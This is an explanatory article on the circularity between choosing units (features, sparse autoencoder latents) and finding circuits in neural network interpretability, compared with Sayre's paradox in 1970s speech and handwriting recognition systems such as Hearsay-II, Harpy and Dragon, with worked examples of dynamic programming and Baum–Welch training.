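# The circularity between finding units and finding circuits in neural networks

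## Features, circuits and why each seems to need the other

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers it acquired in training, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained network turns its input into its output. Researchers usually first split the network's internal activity into basic units, called features, and then trace how the features act on one another to find circuits. The second step needs the first because circuits are made of features. But the first step also needs the result of the second, because there are many ways to split a network's activity, and the best reason for preferring one seems to be that it makes the circuits simple. Engineers who built machines to recognise speech and handwriting met a similar difficulty, Sayre's paradox, in the 1970s.

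### From neurons to dictionaries

A network works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x and computes a new list

h = ReLU(Wx + b),

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The entries of W are the layer's weights and those of b its biases. Training sets them, and they stay the same from then on. The entries of h are the layer's activations, one for each neuron, and they change with every input. A layer of 512 neurons therefore places each input at a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons.

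Neurons are the obvious units to study. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined those in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found some that were easy to interpret, such as a family of neurons that each respond to curved edges at a different angle. But another neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they also make connections hard to trace. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight represents 25 connections that can't be examined separately. Olah and colleagues therefore defined features as directions in a layer's activations, of which a single neuron is a special case.

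The word "feature" has no agreed formal definition. Researchers use it for any variable inside a network that an explanation takes as a basic part, usually a direction. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a feature's activation to predict some concept and to causally affect that concept's presence or expression in the network. The causal requirement already depends on more than the layer that contains the feature.

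A common explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A plane shows how this could work. It has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three fit at 120 degrees to each other. If one feature is active with strength 1, projecting the activation onto its own direction gives 1, and projecting onto either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0, so the feature is recovered exactly. If two features are active at strength 1, each of their projections is only 0.5, so this arrangement works well only when features are rarely active together.

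Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, as Barez and colleagues point out, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which a neuron becomes polysemantic without superposition. The model has a single neuron, either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together and each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

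If features are directions and outnumber the neurons, then finding them is a problem of dictionary learning. A dictionary is a learned list of directions from which one can approximately rebuild any activation of a layer, using only a few directions at a time. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, learned theirs with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that approximates an activation x as

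x̂ = b_d + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, with fᵢ(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)ᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the direction of entry i, and fᵢ(x) is its strength on the input in question. Researchers often call the entries latents, because "feature", as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, already refers to several different ideas. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

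over a large sample of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, a trainable stand-in for the number of active latents, and λ sets how much error the SAE accepts for the sake of fewer of them. Bricken and colleagues applied this to the 512-neuron layer of a very small language model, with 8 billion sample activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and found the latents much easier to interpret than the neurons.

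The training objective of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't refer to the rest of the network. Because training ignored a latent's effect on the output, Bricken and colleagues could use that effect afterwards as an independent check. Any method that lets circuits shape the units loses some of this advantage. Good reconstruction guarantees little without such a check. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs explained 71% of the variance in artificial data but recovered only 9% of the features that the experimenters had planted in it.

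### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a set of units and the connections between them that together produce some behaviour. Olah and colleagues used the term for features and the weights that join them. In InceptionV1, for example, the curve detectors draw mainly on simpler detectors of lines and curves, and they feed detectors of circles and spirals in the next layer. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have components such as attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), researchers later drew circuits between whole components of this kind, and more recently between SAE latents.

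Researchers test whether a unit matters by ablating it, which means removing or altering it and seeing what changes. For example, a language model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers can set an attention head's activation to zero, to its average over many sentences, or to the value it takes on a sentence with different names. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, relies on the last of these because the component then takes only values that it would really produce. If the model's preference for "Mary" collapses, the head matters for the task. A small effect is harder to interpret because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses, later components can partly make up for the loss.

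From the start, researchers have used circuits as evidence for features and features to interpret circuits. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that their curve detectors really detect curves, and three rely on circuits: a curve-detecting algorithm can be read from the incoming weights, the units that receive the detectors' output themselves detect curved things, and weights set by hand to follow the same algorithm behave much like the originals. Olah and colleagues also found that individual weights became meaningful once they knew which features the weights connected. This mutual support does no harm for curve detectors, because the neurons supplied ready-made candidates that both kinds of evidence could confirm, but it becomes a problem when the candidates themselves are in doubt.

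### Features of the activations and features of the model

In January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguished two possible meanings of "the right features". Features of the activations capture the statistical structure of a single layer. One precise criterion for finding them is to choose the dictionary that describes the layer's activations in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the variables the network itself uses to compute. To find them, one would draw a graph of the whole network, with a node for each feature and an arrow wherever an earlier feature helps to compute a later one. The right dictionaries would be those that make this graph simplest, with the fewest arrows and clearly separate modules.

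Each choice of dictionaries D, one per layer, gives a graph G(D). An SAE can score each layer's dictionary separately. Under the other definition, the right D is the one that minimises the complexity of G(D), so nobody can judge D without first choosing a dictionary for every layer and drawing G(D). In principle one could compare the graphs for every possible D, so this isn't a logical paradox, but it does mean that one can't settle D layer by layer before turning to G.

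The Apollo researchers found the same loop in one of the remedies they considered, which was to guess what form the network's features take and build that guess into the dictionary. The favoured way to learn about that form is to first decompose the activations well and then study the resulting circuits. They called this "a bit of a chicken-and-egg situation".

The two kinds of feature can differ because activations inherit structure from the data even when the network doesn't use that structure. For example, if inputs (x, y) always fall on an intricate curve but a network treats x and y as unrelated, the curve will still show up in the activations. A dictionary will then devote latents to the curve, though no computation uses it. Real networks show a similar gap. Hu and colleagues cite work in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require.

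The latents that describe a layer most sparsely can differ from the units the network computes with, even when the network uses everything in the layer. Suppose a layer represents red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. One dictionary has a latent for each combination, so one latent is active at a time. Another has latents for red, blue, square and circle, so two are active at a time. Both have four latents and can reconstruct the activations, so choosing by sparsity selects the first. The first also gives a shorter description if the code simply lists the active latents, because naming one out of four takes 2 bits, while naming two out of four takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6.

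Suppose a later unit responds to red things of any shape. With combined latents, the graph needs two connections to that unit, from "red square" and "red circle". With separate latents, it needs only one. If the later layers use colour and shape independently, the separate dictionary gives the simpler graph, but the SAE has learned the combined one. A different network could have the same activations in this layer and a later unit that fires only for red squares. In that network, the combined dictionary needs one connection and the separate dictionary needs two. The SAE's training data are identical in both cases, so it has no basis for returning different dictionaries, and the one it returns will be wrong for one of the networks.

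Sparsity can also favour separate latents, so correcting for a bias towards combinations would not fix the problem. The Apollo researchers showed this with another calculation, in which two factors each have nine possible elements, with three active on average. Separate latents make a dictionary of 18, with 3 + 3 = 6 active. Combined latents make a dictionary of 81, with 3 × 3 = 9 active if every active pair switches on its own latent. Sparsity favours the separate latents here because fewer of them are active.

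| | Combined latents | Separate latents |
|---|---|---|
| Two colours, two shapes: active at once | 1 | 2 |
| Connections to a later unit for "red" | 2 | 1 |
| Connections to a later unit for "red square" | 1 | 2 |
| Nine elements per factor, three active: active at once | 9 | 6 |

With k active elements in each factor, the combined dictionary has k² active elements and the separate dictionary has 2k. The combined dictionary is sparser at k = 1, the two tie at k = 2, and the separate dictionary is sparser from k = 3 on. But k is a property of the data and has no bearing on whether later layers use the factors singly or in pairs. A network might well compute with the 81 combinations even when the 18 separate elements give a sparser description.

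The two-by-two structure could also be built into the dictionary in advance. A code based on that structure would use one bit for colour and one for shape, so the separate latents would no longer be at a disadvantage. The Apollo researchers called this cheating. The layer's activations contain no evidence that the later computation follows the structure, and in a real network one would first have to find the structure among an unknown number of other latents.

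In their x-squared example, the feature that matters does not stand out in the activations at all. A network takes a number x and approximates x² with ten hidden neurons. Each neuron computes ReLU(wᵢx + bᵢ), and the network adds up their activations with output weights vᵢ, which gives a piecewise linear function of x. As x varies, the activations trace a bent line through ten-dimensional space, but only movement along the direction defined by the output weights changes the output. An SAE trained on the hidden activations will probably not find this direction, because only the output weights determine it.

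The example may seem to prove little, because with a single output anyone can look those weights up. The Apollo researchers therefore scaled it up to 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 such functions. Each function uses ten neurons, so each neuron serves 20 functions on average. Each function has its own ten-dimensional subspace, in which perhaps only one direction matters, and the subspaces overlap. A dictionary for this layer could look quite interpretable, with many latents that each seem to belong to some function, while their connections to the next layer looked hopelessly tangled.

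### Whether the wrong division matters

Other researchers who discussed the argument mostly accepted the examples but disputed how much followed from them. One reply was that a readable basis is useful even if it divides the network's representations in the wrong places. Someone who learns that a network represents red squares knows far more about its concepts than someone who looks only at raw neurons, whether or not the network handles colour and shape separately.

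Another was that later analysis can correct the division. Researchers can change a latent and observe the effect on the output, or check which later units use it, and then regroup the latents accordingly. One participant noted that in the small x-squared network, the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden activations recovers the direction that matters.

Another reply was that attributions, which measure how much one unit contributed to another, may be the same in both dictionaries. When the input is a red square, the later "red" unit receives the same total contribution, all of it from "red square" in one dictionary and from "red" in the other. Red squares and red circles together cover everything red, so on this view the combined dictionary misrepresents nothing.

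The Apollo researchers answered that all these arguments would support using neurons equally well. Neurons represent the activations with no reconstruction error, every linear feature is some combination of them, and in principle one could recover the features by studying what later layers do with them. They argued that the whole purpose of a decomposition is to piece the features together from later computation, so a critic who leaves this to later analysis has conceded the main point. Anyone who uses the gradient method concedes it too, because a gradient carries information from beyond the layer. Changing a latent and watching the output can show that the latent has an effect, but it does not easily distinguish a true feature from a direction close to one.

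This answer is strong against the appeal to later analysis and to attributions. Attributions add up, but only for someone who already knows which latents to add, and the sums get longer. With nine elements per factor, a later unit that reads a single element needs nine connections in the combined dictionary instead of one. The answer is weaker against the first reply, because neurons may be faithful but people cannot read them, and someone who only wants to know which concepts a network represents may not care how it divides them. The Apollo researchers agreed that they had no conclusive argument. They also doubted that existing methods that take in more of the network, such as transcoders (sparse dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input), had yet solved the problem.

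### Separate scores for units and circuits

Researchers have mostly treated finding units and finding circuits as separate tasks. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as decomposing the network, describing the parts and testing the descriptions, then returning to the decomposition if the tests fail. They add that sparse dictionaries split the activations that enter and leave a network's mechanisms, "but not the mechanisms themselves".

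The MIB benchmark has a track for each half. In the circuit track the units are typically the network's own parts, such as attention heads, layers or single neurons. The evaluators ablate everything outside a proposed circuit C and compute its faithfulness,

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m measures how strongly the model separates the correct answer from the answer to an altered input. N is the intact network and ∅ the network with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone separates the answers as strongly as the whole network does. Mueller and colleagues repeat this for circuits of many sizes, so that a method earns credit for finding small ones.

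The other track scores how well researchers find units. They name a variable that an algorithm for the task would need, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25, and submit the features they believe hold it. The evaluators run the model on 17 + 25 but overwrite those features with their values from 30 + 47, a sum without a carry. If the features hold the carried 1, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

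Each score is clean because it holds the other half of the problem fixed, but neither measures whether good units also produce a simple graph. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the benchmark and call the two halves "mutually influential problems". They write that splitting layers into sparse features first might lead to better circuits, and that the choice of features should depend on how they will be used. They leave the joint problem of building causal graphs from more meaningful units to future work. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports the results of a community competition on the benchmark, which kept the same two tracks.

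Hu and colleagues recommend deliberately iterating between units and circuits. They suggest that a researcher treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, work out the mechanism, and then ask whether another unit would have captured it in a form that holds up better across conditions. This is sensible advice, but the researcher must still judge when to stop and which of two pairings of units and circuits is better.

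## 1965–1976: segmenting speech and handwriting before recognising it

Early recognisers of speech and handwriting worked as pipelines. A program cut the signal into pieces, labelled each piece, and looked up the resulting string in a dictionary. Hu and colleagues advise going back and forth between parts and wholes when studying neural networks, but in these pipelines each stage passed a finished answer to the next. This works well for printed text, because the gaps between letters show where to cut. The program compares each letter with stored templates, and if a smudged letter could be "h" or "b", the dictionary lookup usually resolves the ambiguity.

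### Why later stages could not repair a wrong cut

Cursive letters run together without gaps, and a "c" joined to an "l" can look much like a "d". If a program reading "cloud" takes the first two letters for one piece, the labelling stage can do no better than "d", and the string becomes "doud". The dictionary has no such word, so the program picks the nearest one, "loud", which differs by a single letter. To reach "cloud", it would have to replace one letter with two, which means changing the segmentation, and the string of labels doesn't record where else the program could have cut. If the word is "clear", the same mistake produces "dear", which is a real word, so the dictionary stage can't detect the error.

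Speech is harder still. *Dynamic Programming Search for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Ney and Ortmanns, 1999) lists the lack of clear boundaries between sounds, and between words, among the main problems of recognising continuous speech. Speakers start shaping the mouth for the next sound while still making the current one, so part of the evidence for a sound lies in its neighbours. *Speech Understanding Systems* (Woods, Bates and colleagues, 1976) describes a rule that separates "m" from "n" by formant transitions, the shifts in the vocal tract's resonances as it moves from one sound to another. A program that cuts out the consonant and labels it alone loses some of this evidence.

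Word boundaries cause the same problem. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues give the example of "Bob rings" and "Bob brings". The two differ only by a "b" directly after another "b", so a program that has to count the sounds first must guess whether there is one "b" or two at the boundary, even though the rest of the sentence might have settled it.

The philosopher Kenneth Sayre described the difficulty in 1973, in a report on a project to recognise handwritten words by machine. In its usual form, Sayre's paradox is that a program cannot recognise a cursive word without segmenting it, and cannot segment it without recognising it. As with dictionaries and graphs, a program could in principle avoid the loop by trying every combination, but a word with 30 possible cuts has 2³⁰ segmentations, more than a billion. The paradox rules out a program that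 must finish one task before it starts the other.

### Cutting speech by sound alone

Engineers could still hope to build a segmenter so accurate that the order of the stages would hardly matter. Goldberg (1975) measured how close they were in *Segmentation and Labeling of Speech*, a thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. Goldberg's program described the sound at short, regular intervals by a set of numbers and marked a boundary where the numbers changed enough, without using any knowledge of words. At its best it missed 4% of segments and inserted 19% extra ones, which was comparable to the state of the art, and it did almost as well on new speakers.

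In a sentence of 30 sounds, those rates amount to about one missing segment and six extra ones. A missed cut does more harm than an extra one because it gives two sounds a single label, as when "cl" becomes "d", whereas a later stage can rejoin a sound that was split in two. A segmenter that feeds a larger system should therefore err towards too many segments, as Goldberg's did.

The program did worse at labelling. It compared each segment with stored templates for 40 speech sounds, and its first choice was right 28% of the time. The right sound was among its first three choices 55% of the time. These figures overstate the pipeline's accuracy, because Goldberg had corrected serious segmentation errors by hand before the labelling test. If errors were independent, the program's first choices would be right for all five sounds of a five-sound word about once in 600 attempts, and all five sounds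 would be among its first three choices only 5% of the time.

Goldberg points out that people who read spectrograms (pictures of the energy at each frequency over time) do no better than the program when they have no other linguistic clues. Part of the mismatch came from speakers, who do not always produce the sounds a dictionary predicts. When Goldberg scored the labels against a transcription closer to the actual sound, the rates rose to 42% and 65%. Even so, better templates alone seemed unlikely to fix the pipeline, because a segment often did not contain the information needed to label it.

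### Three ways to postpone the decision

In 1971 ARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a five-year project on understanding connected speech. A study committee specified that by 1976 a system should accept about 1,000 words from many cooperative speakers and misinterpret less than 10% of sentences. These misinterpretations were called semantic errors, and a misheard word did not count as one if the system still understood the request correctly. The committee allowed a highly artificial grammar and a narrow task. The systems that followed all used knowledge of words and grammar to make up for uncertain sounds, but they differed in what they left undecided and for how long.

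HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), from the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), answered questions about travel budgets, such as the cost of a trip to Chicago. Wolf explains in *Voice Technology and BBN* that its acoustic stage produced a lattice of alternative labellings. For a handwritten "cloud", a lattice would contain both a "d" and a "c" followed by an "l" as alternatives for the same stretch of ink. HWIM then looked for dictionary words that matched some path through the lattice, and used its grammar to propose words that could stand next to them.

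HWIM's dictionary allowed for sounds that blend by listing the pronunciations that rules of fluent speech would produce. In January 1976 it held 702 words with 1,910 pronunciations. Another component synthesised the expected sound of a proposed word and compared it with the recording. Woods and colleagues used a hard threshold on this comparison to discard poor candidates, and found that it sometimes discarded the correct word as well, even though the previous stage had kept alternatives.

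Hearsay-II, built at Carnegie Mellon, answered questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. Its working memory was a shared database called the blackboard, with separate levels for segments, syllables, words and phrases. Each entry was a hypothesis with a rating, for example that the word "today" ran from millisecond 100 to 600. Independent programs called knowledge sources added hypotheses and revised existing ones. A change on the blackboard triggered the knowledge sources registered for that kind of change, and a scheduler ran the most promising first (Erman and Lesser, 1978, *Hearsay-II*).

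This let the system recover words that it had missed. On the first pass from sounds to words, its candidates included only about 75% of the words spoken. Each correct candidate overlapped in time with about 20 wrong ones and ranked between fourth and fifth on average. In the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", once Hearsay-II had found the phrase "by Feigenbaum and Feldman", the grammar supplied ten words that might precede it. The system checked these against the sound and eliminated five. Of the rest, "any" had a rating of 65 and no other word had more than 25. Since "any" also ended another phrase on the blackboard, "are any", the system joined the two phrases into a complete sentence.

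Hearsay-II revised its words in this way, but not its segment boundaries. Erman and colleagues had tried letting all the levels interact from the start, but found this harmful because the ratings of sounds and single words were too unreliable to guide a search. The final version therefore worked much like a pipeline, completing the segments, then the syllables, then the first word candidates. Its segmenter produced a single sequence of segments without overlaps. The label of each segment stayed open, with a score for each of 98 possible sounds.

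Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon, used the same segmenter for the same task, but then recognised the speech using a single network that a program had compiled beforehand from the dictionary and grammar. The program started with a network of words in which every path was a permitted sentence, replaced each word with a graph of its possible pronunciations, and applied rules for how sounds change where words meet. For 1,011 words, the resulting network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. According to Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), the developers derived the pronunciations partly from recordings, so the graphs captured common ways that neighbouring sounds alter each other. This may be why Harpy could work with a segmenter that used no information about words.

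To recognise a sentence, Harpy looked for the path through the network that best matched the segments. It went through the segments from left to right, extending every surviving path by one step each time. Where several paths met at a node, it kept only the best. It then dropped every path whose total score was much worse than the best, so more paths survived when scores were close than when one path was clearly ahead. Harpy typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes. An earlier system, Dragon, had searched every path by dynamic programming. Harpy's search was faster but was not guaranteed to find the best path.

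Harpy identified words and the boundaries between them together, with no separate stage for finding boundaries. A boundary lay wherever the winning path left one word's graph and entered the next. A path through "rings" and one through "brings" could both be kept until later words gave one of them the better score, as long as neither scored too far below the best path.

### How much of Harpy's lead came from integration

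Erman and colleagues give these results for the end of the project. The branching factor is roughly the number of words the grammar permits at each point. Hearsay-II has two values because its developers tested it with two grammars.

| | HWIM | Hearsay-II | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments | lattice of alternatives | one sequence, labels left open | same as Hearsay-II |
| Task | travel budgets | document retrieval | document retrieval |
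| Vocabulary | 1,097 words | 1,011 words | 1,011 words |
| Branching factor | 196 | 33 and 46 | 33 |
| Test sentences | 124 | 22 | 184 |
| Speakers | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Semantic errors | 56% | 9% and 26% | 5% |
| Million instructions per second of speech | 500 | 85 | 28 |

Harpy was the only system that clearly met the 1971 targets. The steering committee's summary, *Speech understanding systems* (1977), uses a different measure and reports 91% sentence accuracy for Harpy.

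Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist whose research on synthetic speech had contributed to HWIM, attributed Harpy's success to the contents of its network. In a passage that Ney and Ortmanns quote, Klatt concedes that searching a graph of expected sounds may strike an expert as "a naïve and foolish technique", but says it works very well "if the proper acoustic-phonetic details are embodied in the structure". In a 1977 review of the project, Klatt also argued against forcing early decisions, since a system that keeps its uncertainty can often resolve it correctly later. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, gives more of the credit to the search and to compiling knowledge in advance, which left Harpy time to consider many more alternatives.

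The comparison with Hearsay-II is the cleanest test of these explanations, because the two systems shared a segmenter, a vocabulary and a grammar. But the gap between 5% and 9% is weak evidence by itself, since 9% of 22 sentences is only two errors, and one fewer would have matched Harpy's rate. A larger sample makes Harpy's lead more credible. Reddy reports that Hearsay-II, using Harpy's grammar, had a semantic error rate of 16% on about 100 sentences from its own training data.

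Integration was only part of the reason. Erman and colleagues agree that Harpy's efficiency let it keep doubtful paths longer, so it discarded the right one less often. They add that Harpy, by historical accident, had much better rules for the sounds at word boundaries, and that its developers had tested and tuned it far more. The extra tuning was partly a benefit of the design, since a system that needs less computation is easier to test. Hearsay-II could have used the same boundary rules, so that advantage did not come from Harpy's design. Nobody ran Hearsay-II with Harpy's rules, so the results do not show how much each factor contributed.

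HWIM's 56% is much weaker evidence about its design. Its grammar permitted about six times as many words at each point as Harpy's, and Hearsay-II's error rate shows how much a looser grammar could increase errors. HWIM also had no training sentences from its speakers, whereas Harpy had 20 from each. On strings of digits, Harpy's word error rate rose from 2% to 7% when its templates no longer fitted the individual speaker.

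One cannot simply correct HWIM's score for its branching factor either. In another experiment, on 34 sentences, Hearsay-II made 12% semantic errors with its full vocabulary and 21% with a smaller one, even though the smaller vocabulary's grammar permitted only half as many next words on average. Erman and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on where the choices fall. The grammar for the full vocabulary concentrated them at a few points and left few elsewhere.

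Harpy's success supports choosing words, word boundaries and sentence structure together. It is not evidence for choosing the segments in the same step, because Harpy took its segments from a program that considered only the sound. HWIM used words to choose between competing segmentations, but its grammar was so loose that its result cannot show whether this helped.

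## 1975–1990: searching over segmentations and words together

Dragon, whose search Harpy made faster, did not need a separate segmenter. *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Baker, 1975) describes how it searched every sentence the grammar allowed, every pronunciation of each sentence, and every way of stretching each pronunciation over the recording. Teams at IBM and AT&T developed similar methods, and according to *Speech Recognition* (2013) this work became the standard framework of the field. With these methods, a program can use models of each letter or sound to find the boundaries and the words together. It can also learn those models from transcribed examples in which nobody has marked the boundaries.

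### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model is a description of how a signal could have arisen. It moves through a series of states in small steps and produces one observation at each step. For handwriting, a state might be a letter and an observation a thin slice of ink. The recogniser receives the observations y₁, …, y_T but not the states x₁, …, x_T, which is why they are "hidden". "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current one. The probability of a sequence of states together with the observations is then a product,

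P(x, y) = Πₜ a(xₜ₋₁, xₜ) b(xₜ, yₜ),

where a(i, j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and b(j, y) is the probability that state j produces observation y.

Dragon's states were the nodes of a network that, like Harpy's, combined the grammar with the pronunciations of the words. Baker split some sounds into parts, such as "t" into a pause and a release, so a node could stand for "the pause in the 't' of 'what'". The model took a step every ten milliseconds, but a sound could last much longer, so each node had an arrow back to itself. A path through the network might stay at one node for six steps and then move on. The path therefore fixed the boundaries between sounds as well as between words.

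The model gives the probability of a sound given the words, whereas a recogniser needs the probability of the words given the sound. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(words | sound) = P(sound | words) P(words) / P(sound).

P(sound) is the same for every candidate, so the recogniser can search for the words that maximise P(sound | words) P(words). *A Maximum Likelihood Approach to Continuous Speech Recognition* (Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer, 1983) describes recognition as decoding in this sense.

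This framework still allows a separate segmenter. Jelinek's *Continuous speech recognition by statistical methods* (1976) models the acoustic processor as well as the speaker. Baker likewise shows how to estimate, from training recordings, how often a segmenter produces too many or too few segments. The search can then treat the segmenter's boundaries as uncertain evidence and override them.

### One search for the boundaries and the word

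Probabilities multiply along a path, so it is easier to work with their negative logarithms, which add up. These are costs, and a low cost means a high probability. Let C(b; s, t) be the cost of reading the slices after s, up to and including t, as the letter b. Let L(a, b) be the cost of having b follow a. Then the lowest cost of any reading of the first t slices that ends in b is

D(t, b) = min [ D(s, a) + L(a, b) + C(b; s, t) ],

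where the minimum runs over every earlier time s and every letter a. The program works through the slices from left to right and records which s and a gave each minimum. At the end it takes the cheapest complete reading and follows these records back to recover the letters and the boundaries. Baker gives a recursion of this kind over earlier boundary times, and identifies the general method as dynamic programming. Communications engineers knew it as the Viterbi algorithm.

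At each slice, the program keeps only the lowest-penalty reading that ends in a given letter. It can safely discard the others because later penalties depend only on that last letter and where it ended, so a reading with a higher penalty at that point will also have a higher final total.

Suppose a handwritten word has been scanned as five slices. There are four places to cut, so there are 2⁴ = 16 segmentations. The letter models give these costs:

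| Slices | Letter | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 0.4 |
| 2 | l | 0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | d | 1.0 |
| 3 | a | 0.3 |
| 4 | r | 0.4 |
| 5 | k | 0.2 |

Any other letter on any stretch has a penalty of at least 2. If all letter sequences are equally good, L is zero and the program only has to keep the reading with the lowest total penalty up to each slice. Up to slice 2, "cl" totals 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and "d" totals 1.0, so the program keeps "cl". The remaining letters add 0.9, and the result is "clark" with a total of 1.8.

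If the program also has a word list that contains "dark" and "clay" but not "clark", checking each pair of neighbouring letters won't rule out "clark", because every pair in it occurs in one of the two listed words: "cl" and "la" in "clay", "ar" and "rk" in "dark". The program has to keep track of all the letters since the start of the word. Baker treats the Markov assumption as an instruction to define separate states for any two situations that differ in a way that matters later. Here each state is a beginning of a listed word, and the program keeps the best-scoring reading for each one.

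| Up to slice | Shape alone | With the word list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c 0.4 | c 0.4 |
| 2 | cl 0.9 | cl 0.9, d 1.0 |
| 3 | cla 1.2 | cla 1.2, da 1.3 |
| 4 | clar 1.6 | dar 1.7 |
| 5 | clark 1.8 | dark 1.9 |

The table leaves out readings that include a letter with a penalty of 2 or more. "Cla" is still ahead at slice 3, but no listed word starts with "clar", so the program chooses "dark". It doesn't need to decide separately whether there is a boundary after slice 1, because the "d" in "dark" covers slices 1 and 2.

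A real word list would probably include the name "Clark". The program could then give each word a penalty based on its frequency. Since "clark" scores only 0.1 better on shape, the program would choose "dark" if that word were at least 11% more common (e^0.1 ≈ 1.105).

The recursion saves almost nothing for five slices, because the program scores 15 stretches instead of 16 segmentations. The saving grows quickly with length. A word with 30 possible cuts has over a billion segmentations but only 496 stretches. The program scores each stretch once for each letter.

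### What Dragon showed

Baker tested a simplified version of Dragon on 102 utterances from five tasks, with vocabularies of 24 to 194 words and networks of 410 to 2,356 nodes. It recognised 83% of the words and 49% of the utterances correctly. Search time was proportional to the length of the utterance, regardless of how noisy the recording was. By Baker's formula, the search took about 48 times as long as the utterance for the smallest network and 179 times as long for the largest.

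These are modest results for small vocabularies, but they separate search errors from model errors. Dragon considered every path, so it could never discard the right sentence too early. When it made a mistake, either the network lacked the right path or a wrong path scored better. Better results therefore had to come from better models, while a faster search, such as Harpy's, could make larger networks practical.

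Dragon's design also makes it unnecessary to decide which stage should come first. Baker writes that one cannot tell whether the acoustic knowledge is guiding the grammatical analysis or the other way round, because both contribute to the score of every path. Some other systems started from the clearest words, but Dragon does not need to, because its search considers every path that contains them. Picone's *Continuous Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models* likewise describes matching the sounds and decoding the language as one search through a network.

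### Learning the letters without marked boundaries

The ink example assumed we already knew how well each piece of ink matches each letter. To learn this, one could ask people to mark every boundary in a large sample and then collect all the examples of each letter. That is slow, and the marks are partly arbitrary where letters or sounds blend into each other. Without the marks, learning the letters runs into Sayre's paradox again.

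Baum–Welch re-estimation solves this if each sample comes with a transcript. It works as follows:

1. Guess a model for each letter.
2. For each sample, join the models of the letters in its transcript into one long model.
3. Compute the probability of every alignment, meaning every way of assigning the slices to those letters in order.
4. Update each letter's model by counting the slices assigned to it, with each alignment weighted by its probability.
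5. Repeat from step 2 with the new models.

A program can compute the total probability of the alignments without listing them one by one. It uses the same recursion as recognition, but works with probabilities and adds up the alternatives instead of keeping the best. It runs this recursion once from the start of the sample and once from the end. For each slice and letter, it multiplies the two results and divides by the total to get the probability that the slice belongs to that letter.

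*Training Strategies*, part of the manual for the speech recognition toolkit HTK, describes this procedure for continuous speech. The training tool needs a list of the sounds in each utterance but not their start and end times. For the initial guess, a researcher can mark the boundaries in a small part of the data or use a flat start. In a flat start, described in HTK's *Flat Starting with HCOMPV*, every model begins with the average and spread of the whole training set. The first round of training then in effect divides each utterance into equal parts.

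Models that start out identical can become different, as a small example shows. Suppose a scan of the handwritten letters "ol" has four slices: round, round, round, upright. Each letter's model is one number, the probability that a slice of that letter is round. Three-quarters of the slices are round, so a flat start gives both letters 0.75. The boundary between the letters can fall after slice 1, 2 or 3, and we treat these positions as equally likely in advance.

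Since the models are the same, each boundary keeps a probability of one-third in the first round. But the transcript puts "o" before "l", so the last slice, which is upright, belongs to "l" in every alignment. Depending on the boundary, two, one or none of the round slices also belong to "l", for an average of one. The new model of "l" is therefore half round and half upright, while the model of "o" is entirely round. Cutting the sample into two equal halves would have given the same models.

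In the second round, the slices have a probability of ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛ if the boundary is after slice 1, ¼ if it is after slice 2, and ½ if it is after slice 3. Dividing each probability by their sum gives the alignments weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The expected number of round slices in "l" is now 2 × 1/7 + 1 × 2/7 = 4/7, and there is always one upright slice, so the probability of an upright slice in "l" rises to 7/11, or about 0.64.

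| Models after | "o": round | "l": upright | Boundary after slice 1, 2, 3 | Probability of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flat start | 0.75 | 0.25 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.105 |
| round 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 14%, 29%, 57% | 0.292 |
| round 2 | 1 | 0.64 | 9%, 24%, 67% | 0.317 |
| round 3 | 1 | 0.70 | 6%, 21%, 72% | 0.325 |

Further rounds move closer to an "l" that is always upright and a boundary after slice 3. The probability of the sample approaches one-third, because each boundary started with a probability of one-third.

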